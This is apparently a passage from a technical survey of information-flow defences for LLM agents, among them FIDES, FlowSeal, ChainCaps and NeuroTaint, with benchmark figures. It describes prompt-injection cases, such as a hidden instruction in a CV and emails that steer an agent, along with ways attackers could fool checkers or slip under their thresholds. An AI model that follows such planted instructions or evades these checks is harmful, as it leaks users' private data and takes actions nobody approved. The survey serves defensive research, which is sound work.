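Researchers measure leaks from ordinary programs in the same way, by counting possible outputs. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) analyses a tax-checking program that shows an observer only whether a payment exceeds a certain sum. The program has two possible outputs, so it leaks one bit.

A six-digit security code has a million possible values, or just under 20 bits. The table shows how many answers would be enough to convey one code.

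| Answer format | Bits per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 20 |
| Yes, no or unclear | 1.6 | 13 |
| One of 16 options | 4 | 5 |
| A date within one year | 8.5 | 3 |
| A 32-bit integer | 32 | 1 |

An integer of unlimited size can carry an unlimited amount of information, which is a reason to admit only bounded integers, as APPA does. Short text can carry far more information than any format in the table. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a proposal to let a coding agent see function names of up to 30 characters from untrusted documentation. If each character can be a letter, a digit or an underscore, one name can hold about 179 bits. Willison doubts that this is safe, because an attacker could choose a name that reads like an order to delete files.

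The type labels in FIDES don't record how many untrusted values have entered the context. The join of two Booleans is a Boolean, so the context label is the same after twenty yes-or-no answers as after one. A policy that accepts one untrusted Boolean therefore accepts any number of them, unless the operator adds a separate counter.

An attacker can convey less through the answers than their number of bits would allow, because the main model writes the questions. It bases them on the user's request and the answers so far, so it would have no reason to ask twenty questions about the digits of a code. But a request to check each of 200 emails for invoices produces 200 answers, and if the quarantined model reads all the emails together, one malicious email could affect every answer. Willison describes an arrangement that avoids this. A separate model reads each file and returns a Boolean, so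 someone who wrote one file controls only one bit.

A count of bits also doesn't measure the possible damage. If a yes-or-no answer decides whether the agent deletes an account, one false bit can make it delete one wrongly.

### Completion with the checks on

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with the same labels and policy as the ordinary agent. The table shows the share of tasks FIDES completed with the checks on and no attack, and how that share differs from the ordinary agent's under the same checks.

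| Suite | FIDES with GPT-4o (%) | Difference (points) | FIDES with o1 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 59.0 | +22.0 | 64.5 | +16.5 |
| Travel | 41.0 | −32.0 | 68.0 | −7.0 |
| Banking | 52.5 | +15.0 | 56.2 | +18.7 |
| Slack | 47.6 | +27.6 | 54.3 | +37.2 |
| Plain mean | 50.0 | +8 | 60.8 | +16 |

No attack broke the policy in the GPT-4o security tests. When the results are weighted by suite size, FIDES finished about 50 of the 97 tasks with GPT-4o and 60 with o1, compared with about 40 and 44 for the ordinary agent. Travel is the exception because the ordinary agent kept most of the tools it needed there, so hiding the hotel reviews made the work harder without any benefit. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to query the quarantined model when it should have, while o1 used both the variables and the quarantined model better.

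Hiding also seems to protect the main model from distraction. Under attack, FIDES with GPT-4o averaged 50.2 percent, almost the same as without attacks, while the ordinary agent's score in Slack fell by half.

The researchers didn't use constrained decoding in these runs because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The gains therefore come from variables and quarantined queries, and the experiment doesn't test the exception for Booleans. The main model's context became untrusted whenever it inspected an answer drawn from untrusted text, no matter how short the answer was. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 post about bringing these ideas into its products, still lists constrained decoding as future work.

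Without the exception, Costa and colleagues expect an ideal model to complete the 77 of 97 tasks that are data-independent. In banking, o1 completes 56.2 percent of tasks, which matches the ideal of 9 in 16, and in Slack it comes within 3 points of the ideal. Most of the room for improvement is in workspace and travel. But the banking result may be partly luck, because AgentDojo also gives credit for some guesses and for some tasks in which the right response is to do nothing.

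A simpler version of the agent, which has variables but cannot query or inspect them, averaged 45.9 percent with GPT-4o under the checks, not far below FIDES. But some of its successes were guesses, as in travel tasks where it picked the right hotel without seeing any ratings. With o1, the same version averaged only 20.2 percent, perhaps because o1 more often followed its instruction to stop when it needed hidden data. The ability to query hidden text therefore seems to matter more than the GPT-4o scores suggest.

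### The restriction and the machinery

FIDES can fail a task because the program refuses a call, or because the main model fails to work with variables and queries. With the checks off, the drop in task completion from the ordinary agent to FIDES comes from using variables and queries, and the further drop when the checks are turned on comes from the restriction.

| Plain mean over the four suites | GPT-4o | o1 |
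|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, checks off (%) | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| FIDES, checks off (%) | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| FIDES, checks on (%) | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| Cost of the machinery (points) | 23.7 | 6.4 |
| Cost of the restriction (points) | 10.6 | 16.8 |

The paper's introduction reports that the machinery lowers task completion by 6.3 percent, while its results section reports 23.7 percent. Both figures are actually percentage points and come from the same comparison, but the 6.3 is for o1, which the introduction doesn't name, and the 23.7 is for GPT-4o. The table lists 6.4 for o1, and the difference is due to rounding.

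Hiding data in variables reduces task completion much less with o1 than with the weaker GPT-4o, but the policy checks reduce it more. This is presumably because o1, without the checks, could inspect untrusted text and finish tasks that GPT-4o failed anyway. Better models can learn to handle variables, but under this policy they still can't act after reading an untrusted email.

Later models fit this pattern. Kolluri and colleagues also ran FIDES on AgentDojo and counted completed tasks in the same two ways for FIDES as for the ordinary agent.

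| Model | Ordinary agent, any call allowed (%) | FIDES, any call allowed (%) | FIDES, no violations allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 56.3 | 50.3 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 64.3 | 50.1 |
| o4-mini | 70.1 | 75.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 78.9 | 57.1 |

When every call could go through, the three reasoning models completed more tasks with FIDES than with the ordinary agent, even though FIDES hides information. This is possibly because FIDES gives the model longer instructions, which Costa and colleagues had tuned on AgentDojo's workspace tasks. When no violations were allowed, FIDES beat the ordinary agent by 11 to 15 points on every model. GPT-5 still lost about 22 points to the restriction, though a main model that knows the policy can avoid some of that loss.

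Hiding data also costs money because the agent makes extra model calls. Kolluri and colleagues estimated that, with GPT-4o, a FIDES task cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much as an ordinary one, with the lowest ratio in workspace and the highest in Slack. They hadn't tried to reduce these costs.

Microsoft has since released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework hides untrusted results by default. A developer can turn this off and rely on the checks alone, which is easier to debug and lets the main model work from the original text instead of summaries.

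Kravchenko and colleagues compared runs with and without automatic hiding on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks based on a list of common security risks for agents. Under ordinary prompts, hiding lowered the share of runs completed from 55.8 to 26.7 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 72.5 to 65.8 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 70.8 to 40.0 percent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. But fewer attacks succeeded with hiding when the prompts encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data. With Luna, for example, the success rate fell from 25.0 to 5.0 percent.

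These results suggest that hiding untrusted data can still greatly reduce task completion with 2026 models. The comparison may overstate the loss, because the version with hiding also added security instructions and extra tools, and the team was testing a competitor to its own system. But the AgentDojo figures may understate it, because the agent's instructions had been tuned on part of that benchmark. The loss in a new application probably depends on how well its developers teach the model to use variables.

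### Tasks that need the text itself

The agent still cannot complete some tasks because the user has asked it to do whatever an untrusted document says. For example, some banking tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Costa and colleagues consider the agent's failure on these tasks intended.

A fixed list of actions can let the agent complete some of these tasks, but only if the operator can name the possible actions in advance, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or sending an out-of-office reply. The quarantined model can then choose an action from the list and extract the details into variables. This would also work for a file that asks the user to change the account number for their rent, but whoever wrote the file would then choose where the rent goes. The agent would complete the task by giving up the protection that matters most.

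Long tasks create another problem for this approach. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a restricted answer has to compress everything the quarantined agent has seen. A coding assistant that repeatedly reads error messages and revises its strategy may need details that nobody thought to ask for. If it gets only a yes-or-no answer, it can learn that a test failed but not why.

### Leaks through actions and corrupted text

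For the tasks that FIDES can complete, Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality guarantee called explicit secrecy, which Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, had defined to state what taint tracking protects. Take two sets of data, d₁ and d₂, that look the same to an outsider and differ only in their secrets. Let g be the combined effect on the data of the calls the agent makes when it starts from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

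if d₁ and d₂ look the same, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same.

The outsider therefore sees the same result if the same calls run on different secrets. But the definition assumes the calls stay the same, and a secret may change which calls the agent chooses. In the meeting example, the agent creates an event if one of the private emails asks for a meeting and does nothing otherwise. Someone who can see when the user is busy could learn from the new entry that such an email had arrived, even if the entry showed none of its text. The guarantee also doesn't cover what an observer might infer from the timing of calls or the size of network messages.

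Each visible choice between two actions can reveal one bit in this way, so the arithmetic for repeated answers also applies to leaks. An operator who limits the number of narrow answers drawn from secret data also limits how much the agent's choices can reveal about it.

The text that the agent passes along can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The main model still calls the right tools in the right order, but the recipient gets a blank message. A cleverer attacker could make the summary leave out a deadline or praise a particular supplier. The operator can forbid untrusted arguments, but the agent could not then send anyone a summary of outside mail. A milder option is to show the label next to the text, so that the reader knows a stranger may have influenced it.

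## Automatic declassification by tracing influence and checking content

Hiding untrusted text helps only if the main model can work without reading it. If the model has already read a restricted document, software can still check whether the output needs the full restriction. The software can trace which inputs affected the output, or compare an outgoing message with the data it must not reveal. Both methods can relax a one-way restriction without human approval.

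### Regenerating an answer from fewer inputs

Basic taint tracking gives every output the label of the whole context, so one untrusted search result makes an answer untrusted even if the model didn't need that result. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes dropping the labels of inputs that the model didn't need.

1. The program runs the model on the prompt and all the documents, and gets an answer y.
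2. It picks a milder label L′ and keeps only the documents whose labels are at or below L′. It then measures how likely the model finds the same answer y given only those documents.
3. If y is still nearly as likely, the program accepts L′ and tries milder labels. Otherwise it gives up on L′ and everything below it.
4. The program runs the model again on the documents it kept. It returns the new answer, y′, with the label L′ and discards y.

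"Nearly as likely" has an exact meaning:

U(y, all documents) − U(y, documents at or below L′) ≤ λ.

Here U is the negative of perplexity, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to successive pieces of the answer. Suppose this mean is 0.80 with all the documents, which makes the perplexity 1.25. With λ at 0.2, the value the researchers used in their agent test, a drop in the mean to 0.70 passes because it raises the perplexity by only 0.18. A drop to 0.65 raises it by 0.29 and fails.

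In one test conversation, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page that gives about 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million. The model answers 8.4 million. That answer is just as likely without the untrusted page, so the program regenerates it from the trusted page and labels it trusted.

The search for a milder label relies on a model's probabilities and can go wrong, but the label on the new answer is still correct. The program produced y′ without showing the model any document above L′, so none of those documents can have contributed to its text. If the search misses an influence, the user gets a worse answer. For example, a user might ask the agent to book a room unless the meeting has been cancelled, and the cancellation might be in an untrusted email. If the search wrongly treats that email as irrelevant, the agent books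 the room unnecessarily.

The meeting request from the earlier sections stays blocked under this method. Without the emails, the model would be unlikely to propose Friday at 3 pm with Alice and Charlie, so the program would keep the untrusted label. The method helps when the restricted text is left over from an unrelated task. An assistant that read an outside email in the morning could pay a bill from a trusted record in the afternoon, because the payment doesn't depend on the email.

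### How often the milder label was right

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the procedure on Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023, using versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The hardest search covered invented personal records spread over 14 documents, each with its own label, so there were 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, possible combinations. With either model, the program found exactly the right set of minimal labels for 86 percent of the questions. As a baseline, the researchers asked each model which documents it had used. The small model got the whole set right for 2 percent of the questions and the large one for 13 percent.

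In the other two tests, every document was either trusted or untrusted. One used pairs of news articles, with 647 questions for which a milder label was possible. The other used 40 short agent conversations, and a milder label was possible in 20 of them.

| Test | Model | Possible improvements found (%) | Improvements that were too mild (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7B | 56.7 | 22.7 |
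| News articles | 70B | 39.3 | 18.6 |
| Agent conversations | 7B | 85.0 | 5.6 |
| Agent conversations | 70B | 95.0 | 9.5 |

A label was too mild if the correct answer needed a document that the program had dropped. The label was still correct for the regenerated answer, but that answer could be incomplete. In the agent conversations that needed the untrusted document, answers written without it scored about 0.3 lower on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the reference answer. Where the document wasn't needed, the score hardly changed.

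Twenty conversations are too few to estimate how many tasks a working agent would recover. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could use this method, but they left it out for simplicity, so their AgentDojo results don't show its effect either. The procedure also needs extra model calls. With two labels it needs one comparison and one regeneration, but with many unrelated labels the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

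### Tracing influence through paraphrase and decisions

Regeneration avoids having to prove where a particular sentence came from. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that tries to establish this origin. It reads the log of a finished run and looks for a path from an untrusted source, such as a web page, to a consequential action. It checks first for copied text, then for similar meaning, which it measures by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. It also makes this comparison piece by piece to catch a short planted passage in a long page.

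Untrusted text can also influence a tool call that contains none of its words. If a fake policy email makes the agent forward a customer's message to a stranger, the forwarded message contains nothing from the policy email. When NeuroTaint finds no textual match, it replaces the suspect source in the agent's history with a neutral placeholder and has a language model predict whether the agent would still have made the call. NeuroTaint also saves labels with anything the agent writes to memory, so it can connect a document read on Monday to a report written on Thursday.

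The team built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence the action in half of the scenarios but not in the other half. For comparison, the team ran a version of FIDES that treats any path from a source to an action as evidence of influence.

| | Real flows missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 13 | 16 |
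| FIDES, as the team applied it | 92 | 106 |

The 106 false alarms show how much a rule based only on paths can restrict unnecessarily. The 92 misses are harder to interpret, because an ordinary context label would catch every flow within a single session. This version of FIDES raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses and suggests a problem with how the team connected it to those frameworks.

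NeuroTaint audits finished runs and doesn't lift restrictions. If an operator used its verdicts to lift them, the 13 misses, 6.5 percent of the real flows, would become wrongly permitted actions. In ten of the misses, repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory had changed the text too much for NeuroTaint to match it. Regeneration can't make this kind of error, because it runs the model without the source instead of estimating the source's influence.

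In a second test, Cai and colleagues gave NeuroTaint's 203 alarms, 187 of them correct, to models that could either block each flow or dismiss the alarm. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms but also about 8 correct ones. GPT-4.1 mini, a much weaker model, also dismissed all 16, along with about 61 correct ones. The scenarios were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew the matching thresholds could try to write text that stays below them.

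### Labels that record how much influence there was

Ordinary labels record whether a source could have influenced an output, but not how much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing them with graded labels, which would estimate how much information each output carries about each labelled input. It also suggests measuring influence by removing or altering an input and seeing how the agent's likely actions change. A third proposal is to trace influence through the model's internals.

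*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) turns the graded approach into a working measure. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. GIF estimates, in bits, how much small random changes to the numbers for one passage would shift the model's output. In the paper's example, a hidden instruction in an applicant's CV tells a hiring agent to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

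GIF approximates the model near the actual prompt by a channel that adds random noise to a linear signal. If A describes how the output responds to changes in the passage, and τ is the size of those changes, the channel carries

½ log det(I + τAAᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. The logarithm is to base 2 if the answer is in bits. Because the result depends on τ, the 82 bits aren't comparable with the 20 bits needed to convey a six-digit security code. They show that the instruction mattered more than the hiring criteria.

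Štorek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that, under certain conditions, GIF doesn't underestimate the true flow. But the proof covers only small changes around one prompt, and adding or removing a whole malicious instruction is a large change. An operator would also have to choose how many bits of flow to tolerate, and many flows below that limit could add up to a large one.

For now, GIF seems more useful for choosing what a second model should read. On tests that included AgentDojo, it missed almost none of the harmful flows. When Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, reviewed the passages GIF picked out and made the final decision based on their content, it matched or beat the overall accuracy of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, at less than one eightieth of the cost.

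### Rules for recipients, and a model for the doubtful cases

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which limits such a model to one narrow decision. FlowSeal protects confidential records from people who talk an agent into revealing them. In the main example, Jane's agent holds the mental-health diagnoses of a man named Mark, and his ex-wife Emily wants them. She creates a shared page and asks the agent to fill in its professional notes. An agent instructed to get consent before answering requests for information may never apply that instruction here, because the request looks like ordinary collaboration.

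FlowSeal keeps a register of protected records, their owners and the people who may see them. Ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares something and applies a rule based on the recipient.

| Recipient | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Trusted: the owner of the data, or someone the owner has approved | Sends the message |
| Untrusted: someone on a blocklist | Refuses, whatever the message contains |
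| Unknown: everyone else | Sends the message if no protected record is in play; otherwise asks the checker |

The checker is a separate model call that receives the protected records and the proposed message, but not the conversation with Emily. It must answer BLOCKED if the message reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or otherwise derives from a record, and SAFE if it doesn't. The code sends the message only if the answer is SAFE. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent can rewrite the message without the protected data and try again.

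If the agent needs to share a record, it can file an access request that names the record, the recipient, the purpose and the channel. FlowSeal forwards the request to the data's owner. If the owner agrees, the recipient becomes trusted for that record only. Here a person decides whether to release the data, whereas SAFE leaves that decision to software alone.

### Leakage and completed requests

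Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal mainly on 105 simulated scenarios, each run three times, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent and DeepSeek-R1 judging what had leaked. They wrote three attacks, one of which was the shared page. In another, Emily asks the agent to delete the false entries from a list, so that the remaining entries reveal the truth. In the third, the attacker emails the request but has the agent write the answer on a separate page. The results below compare FlowSeal with a detailed system prompt containing instructions to verify identities and get consent.

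| Attack | Protected items leaked with the consent prompt (%) | With FlowSeal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Cleaning up a list | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Request and answer on separate channels | 43.8 | 2.2 |

With FlowSeal, attacks adapted from another benchmark, ConVerse, had a leak rate of 3.3 percent. In one of those leaks, the agent revealed a health detail that the code did not protect because it was missing from the register. With two other models as the agent, the shared-page attack had a leak rate of at most 1.9 percent.

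To measure utility, the researchers rewrote each scenario as a harmless request, such as one for general advice on supporting Mark as a co-parent. The agent completed 72.4 percent of these requests with FlowSeal and 44.7 percent with the consent prompt. The researchers also replaced the checker with fixed answers, which shows directly what automatic release contributes.

| Checker | Leaked in the shared-page attack (%) | Harmless requests completed (%) |
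|---|---|---|
| A model decides | 0.5 | 72.4 |
| Always BLOCKED | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Always SAFE | 24.9 | 79.4 |

The zero follows from the set-up. Every recipient was unknown, every record counted as in play from the start, and the owners ignored all access requests, so an agent that always received BLOCKED could never reply to anyone. A real office would have some trusted recipients and would lose fewer completed tasks. Blocking everything should leak nothing, so the 1.3 percent leak rate probably comes from mistakes by the judge or a route around the check. Differences of about one point in these tables therefore mean little.

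The harmless requests never needed the protected data. When Shim and colleagues changed the scenarios so that sharing was correct and the owner would agree if asked, FlowSeal shared only 32.7 percent of the items, compared with 61 to 67 percent for agents with consent prompts. The researchers attribute the gap to FlowSeal asking for consent less often, an average of 0.71 times per run compared with about once for the others. That can't fully explain it, because FlowSeal shared about half as many items as the others but made less than a third fewer requests. FlowSeal therefore recovers little of the work that involves protected data, though it recovers much of the work that only seems to.

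In a smaller test on live Gmail and Notion accounts, the list attack leaked 34.7 percent of the items when another model merely advised the agent, and none with FlowSeal. That test counted only facts that appeared word for word. The researchers consider paraphrase the checker's main weakness, so the test could have missed the leaks most likely to occur.

### Can the attacker influence the release?

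Low leakage in a test doesn't settle whether an attacker can steer the mechanism. Researchers on programming languages have a stricter standard for this, called robust declassification. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, require that an attacker control neither what a system releases nor whether it releases anything. They illustrate it with one line of code:

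if x then y := declassify(z)

Here z is secret and anyone can read y. An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls what is released. The release is robust only if the attacker can change neither x nor z. An attacker who interferes then learns no more than one who only watches, so an auditor needs to check only the releases that occur without an attack.

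Regeneration passes the content part of this test. A secret document can't contribute words to an answer that the program labels public, because the model wrote that answer without it. But the secret can affect whether the program chooses the public label. Suppose an attacker plants a public note saying that Mark has a certain illness, and the agent can also see Mark's secret record. If the note is right, the answer based on both documents is also likely given the note alone, so the program releases it. If the note is wrong, the record changes the answer and the program keeps the secret label. An attacker who can see whether a message went out could therefore confirm the guess.

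Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also plant distracting text to prevent the program from finding a milder label. Both problems come from the search for that label. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that when the required label is known in advance, the program can skip the search and give the model only the permitted documents from the start. The program then releases an answer whatever the restricted documents contain, so the attacker learns nothing from seeing that an answer was released. But the agent also acts without those documents when it needs them, as in the case of the cancelled meeting.

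FlowSeal doesn't meet the standard, because the person asking for the data influences what the agent writes and when the checker sees it. This would matter little if the checker never made a mistake, since only messages unrelated to the records would get through. The researchers' confidentiality theorem likewise guarantees that no message derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. If the register is complete and the code intercepts every call, the checker is the only part of the guarantee that isn't deterministic, so the guarantee depends on how often the checker makes that mistake on messages that attackers can induce.

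Repeated attempts make even a low error rate significant. If a checker wrongly passed 1 message in 100, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one leak in 50 attempts would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40.

In practice, mistakes aren't independent, and an attacker who finds one wording that works can reuse it. In one of FlowSeal's test runs, the checker passed a vague rewrite when the agent submitted it for review, but the same kind of check then blocked the write. This prevented a leak, but it also shows that verdicts can vary. An attacker could also spread one fact over several messages that each look harmless. This resembles the repeated one-bit answers from a quarantined model, except that nobody can calculate a limit in bits from the form of these messages.

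Myers and colleagues recognised that full robustness is too strict for many useful systems. They define a weaker version in which the program explicitly endorses certain untrusted data, giving it limited influence over a release. FlowSeal's access requests resemble this, since an outsider can prompt a request but the owner decides. In *The Duality of Information Flow*, Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026) proved that a suitable type system can combine robust releases with full non-interference, the rule that secrets must not affect public results. However, their proof is about typed programs and doesn't cover a model's verdict on a text.

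### Whether software should decide alone

The main argument for automatic release is that strict propagation leaves an agent able to do too little. Under it, an ordinary agent completed about half as many AgentDojo tasks, and in the FlowSeal experiment every reply was blocked. Operators may respond by turning the checks off. In that experiment, an interceptor that always received SAFE leaked about 25 percent of the protected items, so a checker that leaks 0.5 to 3.3 percent is a large improvement.

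The main argument against it is that the checker is also a language model and reads text that an attacker has helped to shape. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that such a model has no precise specification of what it will allow, so nobody can prove that it enforces the intended policy. Attackers can also develop one piece of text that works against the agent and another that works against its guard, then combine them. FlowSeal's isolation makes this harder because the checker never sees the conversation. But an agent that has read a malicious email could copy a line from it into the draft, such as a claim that the records are only test data. Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their tests and rely on better models and separate filters to stop it, so their leakage figures don't apply to an agent that reads hostile mail.

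These objections are much weaker against regeneration, so it should come first wherever the agent can act without the restricted text. A content checker lets the agent complete more tasks, and its error rate may be acceptable for data such as meeting notes, where one leak does limited harm. For medical records or passwords, the code could block release to every unknown recipient unless the owner has approved it or issued a signed release token.

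## Restrictions attached to each piece of data, with signed exceptions

A content checker lifts a restriction when it classifies a message as harmless, and it can be wrong. An operator can instead keep the one-way rule and make each restriction narrower, so that it blocks fewer tasks. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving every value a list of the destinations it may still reach. The list can shrink but never grow, and the agent can go beyond it only with a signed exception for one request.

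### Lists that only shrink

ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that intercepts every call the agent makes to its tools. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Jiang and colleagues designed it for chains of calls that are each permitted but together do something forbidden, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary to outsiders.

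The list of destinations is called a budget. Each entry pairs an operation, such as writing a file, with a scope, such as one folder. A budget that contains an entry also contains every narrower version of it, so permission to write anywhere in a reports folder covers its subfolders.

The operator describes each tool in a permission file called a manifest. The manifest sets the starting budget for data from each source and lists the operations the tool may perform. It also sets a pass-through budget, which is the most that the tool's output may ever be permitted to do. When tool t turns the values x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the proxy computes

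B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

Before a call that has an effect, the proxy works out which values contributed to the call's arguments. If r is the permission the call needs, the proxy lets the call through only if

r ∈ B(x) for every contributing value x.

Intersection never adds an entry, so if the proxy allows a call without an exception, every source behind the call must have had permission for it from the start. Jiang and colleagues call this property non-amplification. The proof is the same induction used for the context label, with intersection in place of the join.

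### The salary summary, call by call

Suppose a user asks for a summary that combines the company's salaries with public industry news. The manifest allows salary data to go only to the user's screen, while news may also be sent over the web. The summarising tool passes both permissions through.

1. The agent fetches the news, which gets the budget {display, send}.
2. The agent reads the salary spreadsheet, which gets the budget {display}.
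3. The agent summarises both. The summary's budget is {display, send} ∩ {display, send} ∩ {display} = {display}.
4. The agent shows the summary to the user. This needs "display", so the proxy allows it.
5. The agent tries to send the summary to an outside address. This needs "send", so the proxy blocks it.

A single "secret" label would also have blocked the last call. With a list, the operator can add one destination, such as the finance department's folder, without opening any others. Having m separate destinations gives 2ᵐ possible budgets, and the proxy can store each in m bits. The sets of permitted readers that Costa and colleagues used in FIDES offer similar flexibility in choosing people, but a budget also covers operations such as running code.

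A budget can therefore also limit what untrusted data may trigger. For the meeting request, an operator could let outside email reach the screen and the calendar but not the payment tool. The agent could then read the three emails and create the Friday event, but the operator would have to accept that a stranger could plant a false appointment.

The proxy doesn't inspect the summary's contents. If the summary mentioned only the news, its budget would still be {display}, because the salary data was one of the inputs. Even a tool that reliably removed every salary figure couldn't widen the budget.

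### The context still has one budget

ChainCaps also keeps a context budget, which serves the same purpose as the context label. Each time the model reads something, the proxy intersects the context budget with that item's budget and applies the result to every later call. When Jiang and colleagues removed this tracking, the share of attacks blocked fell by 7 percentage points.

The context budget brings back much of the original problem. Once the agent has read the salaries, it can't send any outside message, even one unrelated to them. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), an independent benchmark of security controls for agents, ChainCaps stopped the agent from copying a secret out. But it also blocked a legitimate copy to a private destination and an unrelated note after a sensitive read. The per-value budgets limit where restricted data can go, but in a single long session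 the context budget determines what the agent can still do.

### Signed exceptions for one request

When a call fails the check, the proxy looks for a declassification token, a code computed from a secret key and the details of the approved request. Each token works once, for one request and for data with one particular history. If the agent changes the recipient or mixes in another document, the token no longer matches.

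Suppose a manager approves sending the salary summary to an outside pay consultant. With the token, the proxy lets that one message through. The token applies to the call, not the data, so the summary's budget remains {display}, and the agent would need a new token to send it to anyone else.

Kravchenko and colleagues use nearly the same design in APPA, where an approval covers one exact call and leaves the context label unchanged. The approver can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, and the operator limits in advance what each may permit. A token stops an attacker from altering a request after approval, but an attacker who influenced the agent earlier may have shaped the request the approver saw.

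Jiang and colleagues don't measure how many tasks the tokens recover. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) give a rough indication with *Flowsh*, a label-tracking command line for agents that also limits each exception to a single command. They ran 17 office tasks three times each with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. The agent completed 58.8 percent of runs when no exceptions were allowed and 88.2 percent when a simulated approver granted every legitimate request. The approver always knew which requests came from an attack, so a real one would do worse.

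### Few attacks and almost no lost tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, 56 with an attack and 26 benign. They ran each task three times with each of five models, with and without the proxy. An attack counted as successful if restricted data reached a destination outside its budget or was used to authorise an action outside it.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps (%) | Attack success with ChainCaps (%) | Benign completion with ChainCaps (%) |
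|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8 | 4.8 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2 | 3.6 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 3.6 | 96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6 | 2.4 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 96 |

Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the benign tasks, so the proxy caused at most about 3 of the 78 benign runs per model to fail. It added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call. Some of the remaining attacks worked because the agent wrote a script to run later or passed data between shell commands, which the proxy can't detect.

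Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks through ChainCaps and a simplified version of FIDES. ChainCaps blocked 24 to 63 percent of the recorded runs, depending on which model produced them, and the simplified FIDES blocked 8 to 24 percent. But the simplified version gave each value a single sensitivity label, whereas the real FIDES can use sets of permitted readers. The comparison shows the benefit of lists over single labels, but it doesn't rank the two systems.

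### Why the AgentDojo agents lost so much more

An ordinary agent lost about half its AgentDojo tasks under a one-way restriction, while these agents lost almost none of theirs, mainly because the tasks were different. Jiang and colleagues describe their benign tasks as workflows that can combine restricted and public data without breaking the policy, such as writing a report or sending an approved message, so a correct policy should not block any of them. Debenedetti and colleagues chose the AgentDojo tasks without any such policy in mind, and many of those tasks require the agent to act on text from strangers.

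The Flowsh results show how much this choice matters. The table covers benign runs with no approver available, grouped by the data each task needed.

| Data the task needed | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and secret | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and secret | 6 of 27 |

If Kim and colleagues had left out the tasks that needed both untrusted and secret data, the same system with the same policy would have completed every run.

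ChainCaps also blocked much more legitimate work on harder benign scenarios, with a false-block rate of 45 percent. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced that rate to 20 percent. These figures are a better guide than the main trial to what an operator should expect from tasks that don't fit the policy neatly.

The quality of the manifests also matters. The main trial used expert manifests, and Jiang and colleagues separately measured the effect of worse ones.

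| Manifests | Attacks blocked (%) | Benign tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9 | 100.0 |
| Naive | 27.3 | 50.0 |

The naive manifests were worse in both respects, presumably because they allowed too much for some tools and too little for others. An operator with poor manifests could therefore lose as many tasks as the AgentDojo agents did and still let most attacks through.

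### What survives a reset

The reset that halved the false blocks returns the context budget to its starting value when a new task begins, so an agent that summarised salaries in the morning can send an unrelated message in the afternoon. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline for developers, advises that an unsupervised agent should do at most two of three things in a session: process untrusted input, access private data, and change things or communicate externally. As with the context budget, the count restarts, in this case when a new session begins with an empty context.

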